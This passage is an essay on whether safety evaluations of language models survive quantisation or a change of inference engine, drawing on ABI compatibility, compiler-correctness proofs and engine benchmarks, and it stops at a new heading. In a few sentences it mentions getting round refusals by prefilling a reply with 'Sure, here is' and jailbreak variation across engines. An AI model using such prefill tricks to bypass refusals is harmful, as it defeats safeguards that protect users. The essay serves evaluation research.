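# Do safety evaluations of an AI model still hold after it is quantised or otherwise modified? The comparison with API and ABI compatibility

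## APIs, ABIs and model weights

A large language model is a program that produces text by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, called weights. Developers usually train a model and test it for safety with each weight stored in 16 bits. Many users run a smaller copy made by quantisation, which means rounding the weights to a small set of values that 4 bits can distinguish. This shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, goes from about 54 gigabytes to 14, small enough to run on a well-equipped home computer.

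*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a practice in which developers evaluate a model's safety at full precision, apply the result to the compressed copy, and hardly ever check again. Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, gives no count of how often this happens, so the claim is best read as one researcher's account of the field. In Ferrara's own tests, compressed models passed short safety checks but still produced stereotypes in longer answers, which is some reason to question whether the full-precision result holds for the compressed copy.

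Software engineering has had a similar problem for decades, because engineers check a program in one form and customers run it in another. Engineers have fairly exact terms for what carries over from one form to the other.

### Source code, compiled code and the two interfaces

Programmers write source code, which is human-readable text in a language such as C or C++. A processor cannot execute this text, so a compiler translates each source file into machine instructions and stores them in an object file. A linker then joins object files into a finished program or a library, which is a collection of functions that many programs share. A function is a named piece of code that a program calls with some values, known as arguments, to get a result. The compiler, the linker and the libraries together make up the toolchain. A shared library usually stays in its own file, and the operating system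 connects it to each program at start-up, so an upgrade can replace the library used by a program that was last compiled years ago.

Two pieces of code that work together need to agree on how they interact, both as source code and once compiled. The application programming interface (API) describes, at the source level, how one piece of software may use another: the names of the functions, the arguments they take and what they return. It does not depend on the hardware. The application binary interface (ABI) specifies how compiled pieces of code call each other's functions and lay out data, which depends on the hardware and the toolchain.

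The University of Manchester's teaching page *Application Binary Interface (ABI)* gives the example of a function declared as `int funcy(int x, int y, int z)`. This declaration is part of the API and specifies that the function takes three whole numbers in that order. If the caller passes them on the stack, a region of memory for temporary values, the ABI determines whether x or z goes on first. The source code doesn't specify which, and a C programmer doesn't need to know. But if the caller and the function follow different rules, the function receives its arguments in reverse order.

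An ABI settles a good many things of this kind:

- The calling convention, meaning where the caller puts the arguments and where it finds the result. Under Microsoft's *Overview of x64 ABI conventions*, which covers 64-bit Windows, the first integer argument goes into a storage slot in the processor named RCX. On 64-bit Linux, with the same processor, it goes into RDI.
- The size and alignment of data. The C type `long` takes 4 bytes on 64-bit Windows and 8 on 64-bit Linux. Alignment is the rule that a value should start at an address divisible by its own size, and compilers leave unused bytes, called padding, to keep to it. One of Microsoft's examples is a structure with 14 bytes of content that takes up 24.
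- The names, or symbols, by which the linker matches a call in one file to a function in another. C++ compilers fold the types of the arguments into the symbol, so that a function `format` can end up as `_ZN9wikipedia7article6formatEv`.
- System calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. The ABI fixes the number that identifies each request and the slots that hold its arguments.

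The third item is open to some dispute. The C++ symbol above comes from *What is ABI, and What Should WG21 Do About It?* (Winters, 2020), a paper for the C++ standards committee that counts any change of name as a change of ABI. NVIDIA's *ABI Compatibility* says that renaming a function typically leaves the ABI intact, because compiled code refers to addresses, not names. The two seem to disagree because they describe different kinds of software. NVIDIA is writing about plug-ins whose functions sit in a table, where a caller selects a function by its position. An ordinary shared library has no such table, and the linker looks up its functions by name.

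A single piece of source code can produce many ABIs because so much depends on the processor and the tools. For this reason, the ABI specification behind most Unix-like systems consists of a generic document and a separate supplement for each processor architecture, as Xinuos' *Foreword* to it explains. An ABI may also change over time on the same machine. An extension compiled for Python 3.10.0 works with 3.10.8, but it must be recompiled for 3.11 unless its author used only a restricted, more stable part of the interface.

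### A new field in a data structure

A change can leave the API intact and break the ABI. NVIDIA's example is a structure, a group of values stored side by side, that holds a version number:

```c
struct Version {
    uint32_t major;
    uint32_t minor;
};
```

Both fields are 4-byte whole numbers, so `major` occupies bytes 0 to 3 and `minor` occupies bytes 4 to 7. In this example, a library fills in the structure with the values 2 and 7, and a program prints them. The program's source refers to `v.minor`, but the compiler replaces that name with an instruction to fetch the four bytes starting at byte 4.

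The library's developers then add a one-byte field, `dummy`, between the other two. The compiler adds three bytes of padding after it so that `minor` still starts at a multiple of four.

| Bytes | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | `major` | `major` |
| 4–7 | `minor` | `dummy`, then three bytes of padding |
| 8–11 | outside the structure | `minor` |

Recompiling the program avoids the problem. The source line still reads `v.minor`, the compiler uses the new declaration to find it at byte 8, and the program prints 2.7. A copy compiled last year still reads bytes 4 to 7, which now hold `dummy` and its padding. If `dummy` is 1 and the padding is zero, it prints 2.1 on an ordinary PC. Padding can also contain leftover data, in which case the number could be anything. Neither case produces an error message. The problem is worse if the old program allocates the memory, because it reserves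 8 bytes, the new library writes 12, and the last four overwrite unrelated data.

KDE's *Binary Compatibility Issues With C++*, the rule book of a large desktop software project, distinguishes two kinds of compatibility. A new release of a library is binary compatible if programs linked to the old one keep running without recompilation. It is source compatible if they need recompiling but no further change. The extra field is source compatible but binary incompatible. A change can also be binary compatible but source incompatible. *100 BC* (Mutz, 2025), a talk by an engineer at the company behind the Qt library, gives an example of each. Adding an optional argument to an existing function keeps old source code valid but breaks old compiled programs, because the symbol they need no longer exists. Adding a second function with the same name and different arguments doesn't affect compiled programs,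 but it can make a line of old source code ambiguous, so that it no longer compiles.

Breaks of this sort do not always show up during linking. When GCC, a widely used compiler, moved to the 2011 edition of C++, its library changed how it stored text strings. The old string object was a single pointer to data kept elsewhere. The new one holds the pointer, the length and the capacity, and is about three times the size. The maintainers gave the new type a different symbol so that a direct mismatch would fail early. But many programs defined their own structures containing strings, and the symbols of those structures did not change. Winters writes that these programs compiled, linked and loaded, and went wrong only when a string passed between old and new code, with very little to indicate the cause.

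Engineers have defences against this. Many Windows structures begin with a field that records their own size, so the library can recognise an older layout. The curl project, which makes a library for transferring files over networks, renames the compiled library whenever its ABI breaks. The old and new files can then sit on one machine, and each program loads the one it was built for. The project last had to do this in October 2006.

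### The same interface, a different function

Baeldung, a tutorial site for programmers, advises developers to do nothing if a library's ABI has not changed, recompile if the ABI has changed but the API has not, and rewrite their code if the API has changed. Changes behind an unchanged API are usually "functionally the same", as the tutorial infers, but a well-documented case from Linux shows why that inference is a mistake.

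The C function `memcpy` copies a block of memory. The rules of C forbid the source and destination to overlap, and provide a second function, `memmove`, for when they do. Many programmers used `memcpy` on overlapping blocks anyway, and this worked for years because the usual implementation copied from the first byte to the last. Then the developers of glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, wrote a faster `memcpy` that on some processors copies from the last byte to the first. Its name, arguments and calling convention stayed the same, so old programs still linked to it, but some of them broke. LWN's *Glibc change exposing bugs* (2010) pointed readers with corrupted sound to the new function. The best-known program to break was Adobe's Flash plug-in, which failed when people upgraded from Fedora 13 to Fedora 14.

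A scaled-down example shows the mechanism. Memory holds the letters ABCDEF, and a program wants to move the last four, CDEF, two places to the left. Copying forwards, it writes C over A, D over B, E over C and F over D, and the first four places read CDEF, as intended. Copying backwards, it starts by writing F over D. Then it writes E over C. The next letter it needs is D, which it has already destroyed, so it copies the F that now stands there, and after that an E where the C should have gone. The result is EFEF. (The real function treated blocks under 80 bytes safely, because it read everything before writing anything. Larger blocks had no such protection.)

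The glibc developers said this was not a bug, and on a strict reading of the C standard they were right. In the Fedora mailing-list thread *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, one contributor agreed but added that being right did not help people whose plug-in had stopped working. Chris Adams went further in the same thread and called the new behaviour an ABI change, "even if an undocumented one".

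The narrower usage of "ABI" seems better than Adams's broader one, because it separates whether compiled parts fit together, which ABI compatibility guarantees, from what they do once fitted. The broader sense does have some merit. Winters, too, counts more than layout as ABI, and includes what the bytes mean. If one piece of code files an item in a table by one formula, and another searches for it by a different formula, the search fails even though every byte is in the right place. But the formula is still an agreement about data that both sides handle, whereas the order in which `memcpy` moves its bytes is private to the function until someone depends on it. If the ABI included every behaviour that some program depends on, almost any repair would break it. Mutz observes that even a bug fix may break programs, and puts this under a separate heading, "behaviour compat".

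Library maintainers tend to treat ABI compatibility and stable behaviour as separate promises. curl's developers promise to preserve both the ABI and established, documented behaviour. Python's *C API and ABI Stability* is more explicit about the difference. The stable ABI prevents missing symbols and data corruption caused by layout changes, but other changes in Python can still alter how an extension behaves, so extension developers are advised to test against every minor Python version they support.

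The argument over `memcpy` was also about testing. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had opened the bug report on Sourceware, which hosts glibc, with a patch that would have made `memcpy` safe for overlapping blocks. His main objection was that the library picked its copying routine to suit the processor. A developer might test a program thoroughly on one machine and ship it to people with a different processor, so that "what was tested wasn't necessarily at all what the user sees".

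The maintainers chose a different repair. In glibc's *PATCH* (2011), the developer H.J. Lu put two functions named `memcpy` into the library under different version labels. Programs linked before the change use the old label, which now points to the safe `memmove`, and newly linked programs get the fast routine. Lu tested this with two copies of a small program that copies the word "hello" into memory overlapping the original. The debugger showed that the copy linked the old way called `memmove` and the other called the new `memcpy`. The function a program runs therefore depends on when it was last linked. One commenter on Sourceware objected that a faulty program would break as soon as anyone rebuilt it. A maintainer replied that relinking without retesting was irresponsible. Another participant answered that nobody can test every path through a program.

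### Weights, tokens and refusals

The weights of a language model are the numbers learned in training that determine what it computes. Training starts from roughly random values and adjusts them in small steps, using a vast amount of text, until the model predicts the text well. Programmers don't choose the individual weights. If the model declines to explain how to build a bomb, the refusal results from the arithmetic as a whole, not from a rule on a particular line of the file.

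A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The user or provider sets the temperature, *T*. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and testers commonly pick that token every time. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again, so each choice affects all the later ones. A refusal is often recognisable from its first few words ("I can't help with"), and a model that has begun a reply with "Sure, here is" will usually go on to help.

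A safety evaluation is an attempt to measure such behaviour. In the simplest kind, evaluators assemble a set of prompts, collect the model's replies, have people or another program judge each reply, and report a rate. If a model declines 480 of 500 harmful requests, its refusal rate on that set is 96 per cent. Developers want a high refusal rate on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, and evaluators usually measure refusals of harmless requests separately, as over-refusal. Many evaluations test for other things, such as bias or dangerous knowledge, but most follow the same steps.

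That number depends on the weights, but also on the temperature, the standing instructions placed ahead of each prompt, the software that does the arithmetic and the chip it runs on. Here, a "version" of a model is one particular set of weights together with the software, hardware and settings used to run it. The original version is the one the evaluators tested.

An AI model can go through several steps before it reaches a user. The developer trains it on general text, trains it further on examples of good answers and proper refusals, and evaluates it. If it is an open-weight model, the developer then publishes the 16-bit weights along with the evaluation results. After the evaluation and release, volunteers and companies convert the weights to 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. Some remove parts of the network to save memory, and some train the model further for their own purposes. They upload the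 modified versions, often under names close to the original. A user then picks a file that fits their computer and runs it in whatever program they have.

When a company keeps a model's weights private, its customers use the model over the internet through what the industry also calls an API, a fixed format for sending text and getting text back. The provider could switch to a cheaper version of the model without changing that format. Every customer's software would keep working, and nothing in the format would reveal that the answers now came from different weights. `memcpy` likewise kept its name and arguments when its implementation changed.

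### The comparison

It is easy to check whether a modified model fits the software that runs it. A 4-bit file either loads or it doesn't, and once loaded it takes in and produces tokens as the original does. It is harder to tell whether it behaves the same, and here Ferrara concludes that "an evaluation is only valid for the artifact it was run on". This is a sensible rule for record-keeping, since it takes little effort to note which version the evaluators tested, but it would be a very strict rule for deciding what a test result lets us infer about other versions. Nobody applies it to ordinary software. A programmer who has shown that the source code never divides by zero can reasonably expect the same of the compiled program, provided the compiler is correct.

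The comparison to be tested is whether evaluating a model before it is modified for deployment is like checking a program's source code before it is compiled. If the comparison holds, we can learn a good deal about the 4-bit copy from results obtained at 16 bits, and we should be able to state which results carry over and under what conditions. Otherwise, the copy needs its own evaluation, or at least a simpler check that can substitute for one.

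Evaluators have to run a language model on a sample of prompts, because they cannot reason from its weights to a conclusion about every input it will ever receive, as a programmer sometimes can from source code. Evaluation is therefore closer to trying out a program on the developer's own machine, the kind of testing that Torvalds complained about.

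## Which properties a correct compiler preserves

Unlike ABI compatibility, compiler correctness concerns what the program does. The definition of "correct" determines which facts about the source program remain true of the compiled program.

### Behaviours as sets of traces

A trace records what a program read and printed during one run, which files it opened, and whether it finished, crashed or ran forever. Most programs have many possible traces, because inputs differ and some languages leave certain choices open. *B*(*P*) below stands for the set of all traces a program *P* can produce.

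Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into assembly code (a readable notation for machine instructions) for a processor popular in aircraft. Leroy's team wrote most of the compiler in Coq, a tool for checking mathematical proofs, and used Coq to check a proof that the translation preserves behaviour.

Requiring a source program *S* and its compiled version *C* to have exactly the same traces is too strict to be usable, according to Leroy. The C language doesn't specify, for instance, which function runs first in `f() + g()`. If `f` prints "a" and `g` prints "b", the source has two possible traces, "ab" and "ba", but a compiled program that always calls `f` first has only "ab". Compilers may also remove errors. A source program that divides by zero and never uses the result may crash, but the compiled program won't if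 the compiler has removed the division.

The usual requirement is therefore semantic preservation, which means that the compiled program does only what the source allows. If *S* never performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array, then

*B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*S*)

where ⊆ means that every trace in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand one. The condition about undefined operations matters in practice. The programs that called `memcpy` on overlapping blocks had broken a rule of C, and semantic preservation promises nothing about such programs.

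A trace property is a condition that we can check on one run at a time, such as "the program never divides by zero". Formally, it is the set π of all traces that meet the condition, and a program satisfies it if *B*(*P*) ⊆ π. Semantic preservation holds exactly when every trace property of the source carries over to the compiled program, an equivalence that Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, state for compilers in general. The proof is short:

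- Suppose *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*S*), and *S* satisfies π. Then *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*S*) ⊆ π, so *C* satisfies π.
- Suppose instead that every trace property of *S* also holds for *C*. Take π to be *B*(*S*) itself, the property of doing only what *S* can do. *S* satisfies it trivially, so *C* must satisfy it too, and *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*S*).

This is why it is worth proving a compiler correct. Programmers can then prove any trace property on the source and rely on it in the compiled program, even if the compiler's developers never thought of that property. The compiler can also be proved correct one pass at a time. CompCert makes 14 passes, and if each one preserves behaviour, the whole compiler does.

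### Properties that concern several runs

Some requirements apply to a program's whole set of runs and, unlike trace properties, cannot be checked one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives them a general definition. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a program *P* satisfies it if *B*(*P*), the set of all its traces, is one of those sets.

In their example of what can go wrong, a program holds a secret bit and prints one bit. The source allows it to print 0, 1 or the secret, and the compiler produces a version that always prints the secret.

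| Secret bit | The source may print | The compiled program prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The compilation is correct, because the source allows everything that the compiled program prints. But the compiled program violates the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, since anyone who reads its output learns the secret. The source meets this policy, because both rows allow the same outputs. A single run can't show the violation, since the source could also have printed a 1 when the secret was 1, so we have to compare runs with different secrets.

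This policy restricts which outputs are possible, but not how often each occurs. If the source actually chose among its three options at random with equal probability, its output would match the secret two times in three. An observer who ran it repeatedly would soon work out the secret, even though the policy holds.

A compiler that preserved every hyperproperty would have to keep every trace. Ordinary compilation can remove traces, so it preserves only the hyperproperties that removing traces cannot make false. Clarkson and Schneider call these subset-closed.

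The problem does not arise if the source is deterministic, meaning that it has exactly one trace for each input. The compiled program must produce some trace for each input, and semantic preservation allows only that one. Then *B*(*C*) = *B*(*S*), so every hyperproperty is preserved, as well as every trace property. CompCert's version of C is deterministic in this sense because Leroy's team fixed the order of evaluation and other details that the C standard leaves open.

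### Whether a refusal rate carries over

"The model never explains how to build a bomb" is a trace property, because one bad reply violates it. A refusal rate, such as 480 refusals out of 500, is a hyperproperty, because it describes the replies taken together. The closest example in Clarkson and Schneider is a contract for a computer service. A requirement that the mean response time in each run be under a second is a trace property, but applying the same limit to the mean over all runs makes it a hyperproperty, because a slow run is then acceptable if the others are fast enough.

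Semantic preservation does not guarantee that an average like this stays the same. Suppose a model chooses its words at random, at a temperature where it refuses each of the 500 requests 96 per cent of the time. For every request, the possible traces include both a refusal and a harmful answer. A modified model that always gave the harmful answer would have a refusal rate of zero, but it would still count as a correct compilation because the original could have given the same answers.

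One remedy is to make the probabilities part of the behaviour. Clarkson and Schneider show how to do this by recording the probability of every step in each trace. A version with different probabilities then has traces that the original lacks, so it no longer counts as correct. But this requires exactly equal probabilities, which no one could expect after rounding billions of weights.

Evaluators could also restate the result as a worst-case claim that the model can give harmful answers to at most 20 of the 500 requests, however many times each is sent. A correct compilation would preserve this claim, because removing traces cannot raise that number. The claim is still a hyperproperty, because refuting it takes harmful answers to 21 different requests. However, the usual evaluation doesn't establish it. If the evaluators collected only one reply to each request, the model may well answer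 a request it refused if they send it again.

An evaluation can also be treated as a single run of a test program that sends 500 requests and prints a count. "The count is at least 480" is then a trace property of the test program. The program has this property only if every possible run gives at least 480, and one run with that result doesn't show this for a model that samples its words.

These distinctions do not matter for a deterministic model, which gives only one reply to each request. A model is deterministic if the software always picks the highest-scoring token and the arithmetic always gives the same result, though a change of software or hardware can change that result. A version that preserved the original's behaviour would give the same 500 replies and therefore the same 480 refusals.

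### Programs linked with unknown code

So far *S* has been a complete program. A library is only part of one, and its developers don't know which applications will use it. Abate and colleagues call the surrounding code the context, and say that a partial program robustly satisfies a property if the property holds in every context. A compiler robustly preserves the property if any library that satisfies it in every source-language context still satisfies it, once compiled, in every machine-code context, including those written by an attacker.

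Mainstream compilers give no such guarantee. Abate and colleagues consider a library for encrypting web traffic. Its developers may have shown that no sequence of calls through its API reveals the server's private key. But once the library is compiled and linked into a large C program, a bug elsewhere in that program may allow an attacker to read the key from memory without using the API.

*Fully Abstract and Robust Compilation* (Abate, Busi and Tsampas, 2020) gives a smaller example. A function that takes a truth value and returns a number in the source language can be passed any whole number in the target language. The compiler represents false as 0 and true as 1, and makes the compiled function return 42 for every other input. A function that never returns 42 in the source will therefore return it after compilation if machine code passes it a 7. The compiler correctly handles every input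 that the source function could have received. It even satisfies full abstraction, a long-standing criterion for secure compilers, which requires that two programs that behave the same in every source context also behave the same in every target context after compilation.

To prove robust preservation for trace properties, one has to show that for every trace the compiled library can produce in some machine-code context, the original library can produce the same trace in some source context. The example fails this condition because no source context can pass a 7.

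*Robust Hyperproperty Preservation for Secure Compilation* (Garg, Hriţcu and colleagues, 2017) explains that hyperproperties require more, because the proof has to supply one source context that accounts for all the traces at once. The difference matters for secrets. If a compiled context reads a private number and prints it, a source context can reproduce that one trace by happening to print the right number, but it cannot reproduce two runs with different private numbers, because a fixed guess is wrong in at least one of them.

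An open-weight model is more like a library than a complete program. Its developer evaluates it with certain standing instructions, but the people who download it write their own, connect it to search engines or email accounts, and feed its replies into other software. Users would like to know that the model refuses dangerous requests in any application, which is a claim of robust satisfaction.

The theory of robust preservation doesn't provide this, because it starts from a property that the source already satisfies in every context. Evaluators can try only a limited number of applications, so they can't establish such a property even for the original version. Another problem resembles that of the function that received a 7. A company that serves a model over the internet can prevent customers from writing the first words of the model's reply, but someone who has the weights can begin the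 reply with "Sure, here is" and let the model continue. An evaluation run through the company's interface would not have included that input.

### Passwords left in memory

A proof of semantic preservation covers only the events that the definition of a trace includes. Careful programmers overwrite a password as soon as the program has checked it, in case a later bug exposes the memory:

```c
char *password = malloc(64);
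/* read the password and check it */
memset(password, 0, 64);
free(password);
```

Here `memset` fills the 64 bytes with zeros and `free` releases the memory. The program never reads the zeros, so many compilers delete the `memset` to save time. The C standard lets compilers skip work that has no needed side effect and whose result the program never uses, according to a clause quoted in SEI's guidance on secure programming. The trace doesn't include what remains in memory after `free`, so the compilation is correct even though the password is still there.

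*Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) traces complaints about compilers removing code that erases memory to a 2002 GCC bug report, "Optimizer Removes Code Necessary for Security". It examines eleven well-known security projects, all of which had written their own function for erasing memory. Four used a technique that could fail, and another four did not use their function consistently. A common technique was to put the erasing function in a separate source file, so that the compiler could not determine what it did. This works until someone switches on link-time optimisation, which lets the toolchain analyse all the files together. Yang and colleagues also modified a compiler to keep such erasures, with almost no loss of speed.

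Checking for leaks of this kind is much harder than checking for correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that an algorithm can confirm in polynomial time that a compiler removed only useless writes. Whether the removal created a new leak is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. Even for programs with finitely many states, the problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and no fast method is known for the hardest of those. But they also found that for several other compiler transformations, a correct result is also a secure one.

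### Constant-time cryptography

If a program takes longer when a bit of its secret key is 1 than when it is 0, an attacker who times enough runs can recover the key. Cryptographers therefore write constant-time code, in which neither the order of the instructions nor the memory addresses depend on a secret. To choose between `x` and `y` according to a secret bit, they avoid an `if` and compute

```c
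(x & mask) | (y & ~mask)
```

where `mask` is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. The `&` keeps the digits of a number where the mask has ones, and `~` reverses the mask. The result is `x` in one case and `y` in the other, after the same operations.

LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, has an optimisation that replaces this pattern with a single "select" operation. On 64-bit PCs, the select sometimes becomes an instruction that takes the same time whichever value it selects. On some other processors, it can become the branch the programmer was trying to avoid, although the function still returns the right answer.

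In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of two compilers and seven levels of optimisation. They then ran the compiled code in an emulator with different secret keys and compared the instructions executed and the memory addresses accessed. Of the 5,716 binaries (compiled files) they managed to build, 7.5 per cent contained at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4 per cent contained at least one memory access that did. The affected libraries included HACL\*, whose source code had been formally proved free of these leaks.

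The percentages depend heavily on the mix of compilers and processors, and the most common processors did better. Some of the leaks may be useless to an attacker. But Schneider and colleagues could not prove that the remaining binaries had no leaks. They also found that an apparently harmless edit, such as moving the calculation of the mask into its own function, was enough to bring the problem back in code that had compiled safely everywhere.

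Correct compilers can fail to preserve constant time because ordinary traces don't record timing. Constant time is also a hyperproperty, since it compares runs with different secrets, but that alone would not explain the failures, because this kind of code is largely deterministic and its hyperproperties should carry over. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes how researchers can add timing to a trace by including the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access. Researchers have used these richer traces to prove that a slightly modified CompCert and the compiler for Jasmin, a language designed for cryptography, preserve constant time.

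Mainstream compilers may eventually help programmers preserve constant time too. The security company Trail of Bits proposes a special select operation that LLVM's optimisations must leave alone, and reports that it preserved constant time at every optimisation level in early tests (*Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code*, 2025). A developer was still revising the ARM64 part of the change in May 2026 (Alexandre, *Native ct.select support for ARM64*, 2026).

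Other researchers check the compiled program itself. *FreeSBee* (2026) adds a constant-time step to CompCert, then confirms the result on a test application with measurements and a timing analysis of the binary. *DALC-CT* (2026) recommends verifying low-level code because a constant-time property of the source may not survive compilation. Checking the binary isn't always enough, because modern processors predict which way a branch will go and start on the next instructions early. A wrong prediction can skip a safety check and expose a secret in code that would be constant-time without branch prediction. *VellSSLH* (2026) adds protections against this in LLVM, supported by more than 300,000 lines of machine-checked definitions and proofs.

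Unlike leftover memory and timing, a model's refusals are text, which any sensible definition of its behaviour would include. If someone could prove semantic preservation for a modified model that runs deterministically, the original model's refusals would carry over. But such a proof needs an exact statement of which changes in the text are acceptable, and models have no specification that provides one.

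### Checking each compilation, and testing the result

CompCert's proof covers every program it compiles. Translation validation is a less ambitious alternative that checks each compilation separately. An ordinary compiler produces the output, and a separate program, the validator, compares it with the source and tries to establish that the semantics are preserved. Engineers reject the compiled code if the validator fails to establish this, even though the code may be correct. Some false alarms are inevitable, because semantic preservation is undecidable in general.

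Leroy shows that an unverified compiler with a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. This is attractive when checking a result is easier than proving that the method always works. Leroy's example is instruction scheduling, in which a compiler reorders instructions to suit the processor. The reordering algorithm can be as complicated as necessary, since only the validator needs a proof.

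Leroy also describes certifying compilers, which produce compiled code along with a proof that it has a stated property, such as memory safety. The proof does not compare the compiled code with the source. The customer can check the proof without trusting the supplier.

None of these methods has replaced testing. Leroy points out that compiler bugs matter relatively little for ordinary software, because testers run the compiled program and can find the compiler's mistakes along with the programmer's. Developers of safety-critical software rely more on proofs about source code, which a compiler bug can invalidate without warning. Some therefore turn off all optimisations and review the assembly code by hand, which Leroy considers expensive and incomplete.

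A verified compiler removes much of this risk. By early 2011, researchers had used about six years of processor time testing the latest version of CompCert, a verified compiler, on randomly generated C programs. It was the only compiler they tried in which they found no case of wrong code. But in the version that Leroy describes, the proof does not cover the parser that reads the C text, or the assembler and linker that produce the final file. It also can't show that the specification is right, or that the processor works as its manual describes. Running the finished program on the actual hardware tests all of these together.

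Evaluating a language model at 16 bits provides no such check on a 4-bit copy, because the rounding happens after the tests.

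## The same weights on different software and hardware

The comparison with compiled code fits best when the weights are unchanged and only the software or hardware running them differs. Weights run inside an inference engine, the program that turns the user's text into tokens, does the arithmetic and picks each new token. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 inference engines in January 2026. A developer may evaluate a model on one engine, and a user may run the same file on a different engine and chip.

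### What has to match

A model and its engine need an agreement similar to an ABI. It covers at least these parts:

- The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. Training ties the weights to one particular numbering.
- Special tokens, which are markers that don't occur in ordinary text. One may open the whole sequence, for example, and another may end a reply.
- The chat template, a short script that wraps each message in special tokens to show who is speaking.
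- The layout of the tensors, the large arrays that hold the weights. The engine needs the name and shape of each array and the order of the numbers in it.
- The number format. BF16 and FP16 both take 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of numbers with less precision. The bits that represent 1 in BF16 represent 1.875 in FP16.
- The sampling code, which picks a token from the scores. Besides applying the temperature, it may penalise repetition or exclude unlikely tokens.

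A mistake in the tensor layout or the number format is usually obvious, because the file fails to load or the model produces gibberish. Mistakes in the prompt are harder to notice, because a model accepts any sequence of tokens and continues it. The old program in NVIDIA's example similarly read the wrong four bytes and printed a plausible version number.

*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 model files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Of these, 26 lacked the entry that specifies how to split text before tokenising it. Without that entry, the engine logs a warning and uses a generic rule. For one small coding model, this changed 6 to 8 per cent of the tokens in the prompts, mostly indentation and spaces, and all 12 files of that model did badly. Patodiya does not attribute the poor results to the tokeniser, because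 the other 14 files that lacked the entry worked.

### A wrong chat template

The effect of a wrong chat template is clearer. Patodiya also tested two community-uploaded files of a larger coding model, deepseek-coder-6.7B. Neither file contained a template, so Ollama used a generic one that differed from the format in the model's documentation. In 28 of 30 answers to a short test, the model went on to invent further turns of the conversation. On the full test of 164 programming tasks, the model solved 16 with one file and 18 with the other. With the right template, it solved 98 and 101.

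A similar failure affected Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model is known for tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something, such as search the web. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce the model's official results on vLLM, an engine that many providers use. Moonshot's own service had made about 1,300 valid tool calls in 4,000 requests, but the model made only 218 on vLLM.

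Most of the failures occurred because the prompts didn't end with the special tokens that open the assistant's turn. The function that builds Kimi K2's prompts adds these tokens only if the engine sets an option. The function didn't declare this option by name because it accepted any extra arguments. For security, vLLM passes only the options that a function declares, so it dropped this one without an error message. The model then continued the conversation in plain text instead of beginning a reply.

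There were two smaller mismatches. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, which the template then printed into the prompt as literal text. It also discarded some usable tool calls because their labels were not in the expected format. After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 without any change to the weights.

These cases concern programming and tool calls, but a template may also affect refusals. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) trained Llama 2 chat models further on maths problems, using five templates. The models were generally safer with templates that included the chat markers than with plain text. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that models learn to associate refusal with the markers that separate user from assistant, which would explain this result.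 Both papers studied models that had been trained further, so they don't show how a wrong template affects refusals in an otherwise unchanged model.

### Defaults that differ between engines

Pape and colleagues measured how much the choice of engine affects a model's results. They ran five models on five engines and on transformers, a widely used reference implementation, keeping the weights, 16-bit format, graphics card and chat template the same throughout. They sent prompts one at a time and used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

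| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5 | 90.8 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 90.5 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 90.5 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 90.8 |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 90.5 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 90.5 |

The Qwen3 model scored almost the same everywhere. The DeepSeek model lost 16.6 percentage points on Ollama, and Pape and colleagues traced much of this to two defaults. First, Ollama added a second start-of-sequence token to the prompt, even in a mode that is supposed to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. LMDeploy also added the extra token. The Qwen3 model's template has no such token, which helps explain why its score barely changed. Second, Ollama made any token that had already appeared less likely to be chosen, which hurts step-by-step arithmetic because numbers have to recur. Turning this penalty off raised the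 DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points.

In a separate test on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get harmful answers, the DeepSeek model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. This is a large difference for a safety evaluation, but the two defaults affected this model most and may account for a good part of it. Anyone who knows about such defaults can correct them.

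Some differences remained after Pape and colleagues aligned the prompts and settings. For example, when two tokens have the same score, the reference implementation picks the one with the lower number, whereas LMDeploy picks whichever its parallel code happens to finish with. Making LMDeploy follow the reference rule lowered the DeepSeek model's score on a science test by 3.5 points, or 7 questions out of 198. Other optimisations raised some scores and lowered others, with no consistent pattern.

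Published evaluations often leave out the information needed to check for any of this. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 papers that had run open-weight models locally and released no code. Only 36 per cent of them named the engine.

### The order of additions

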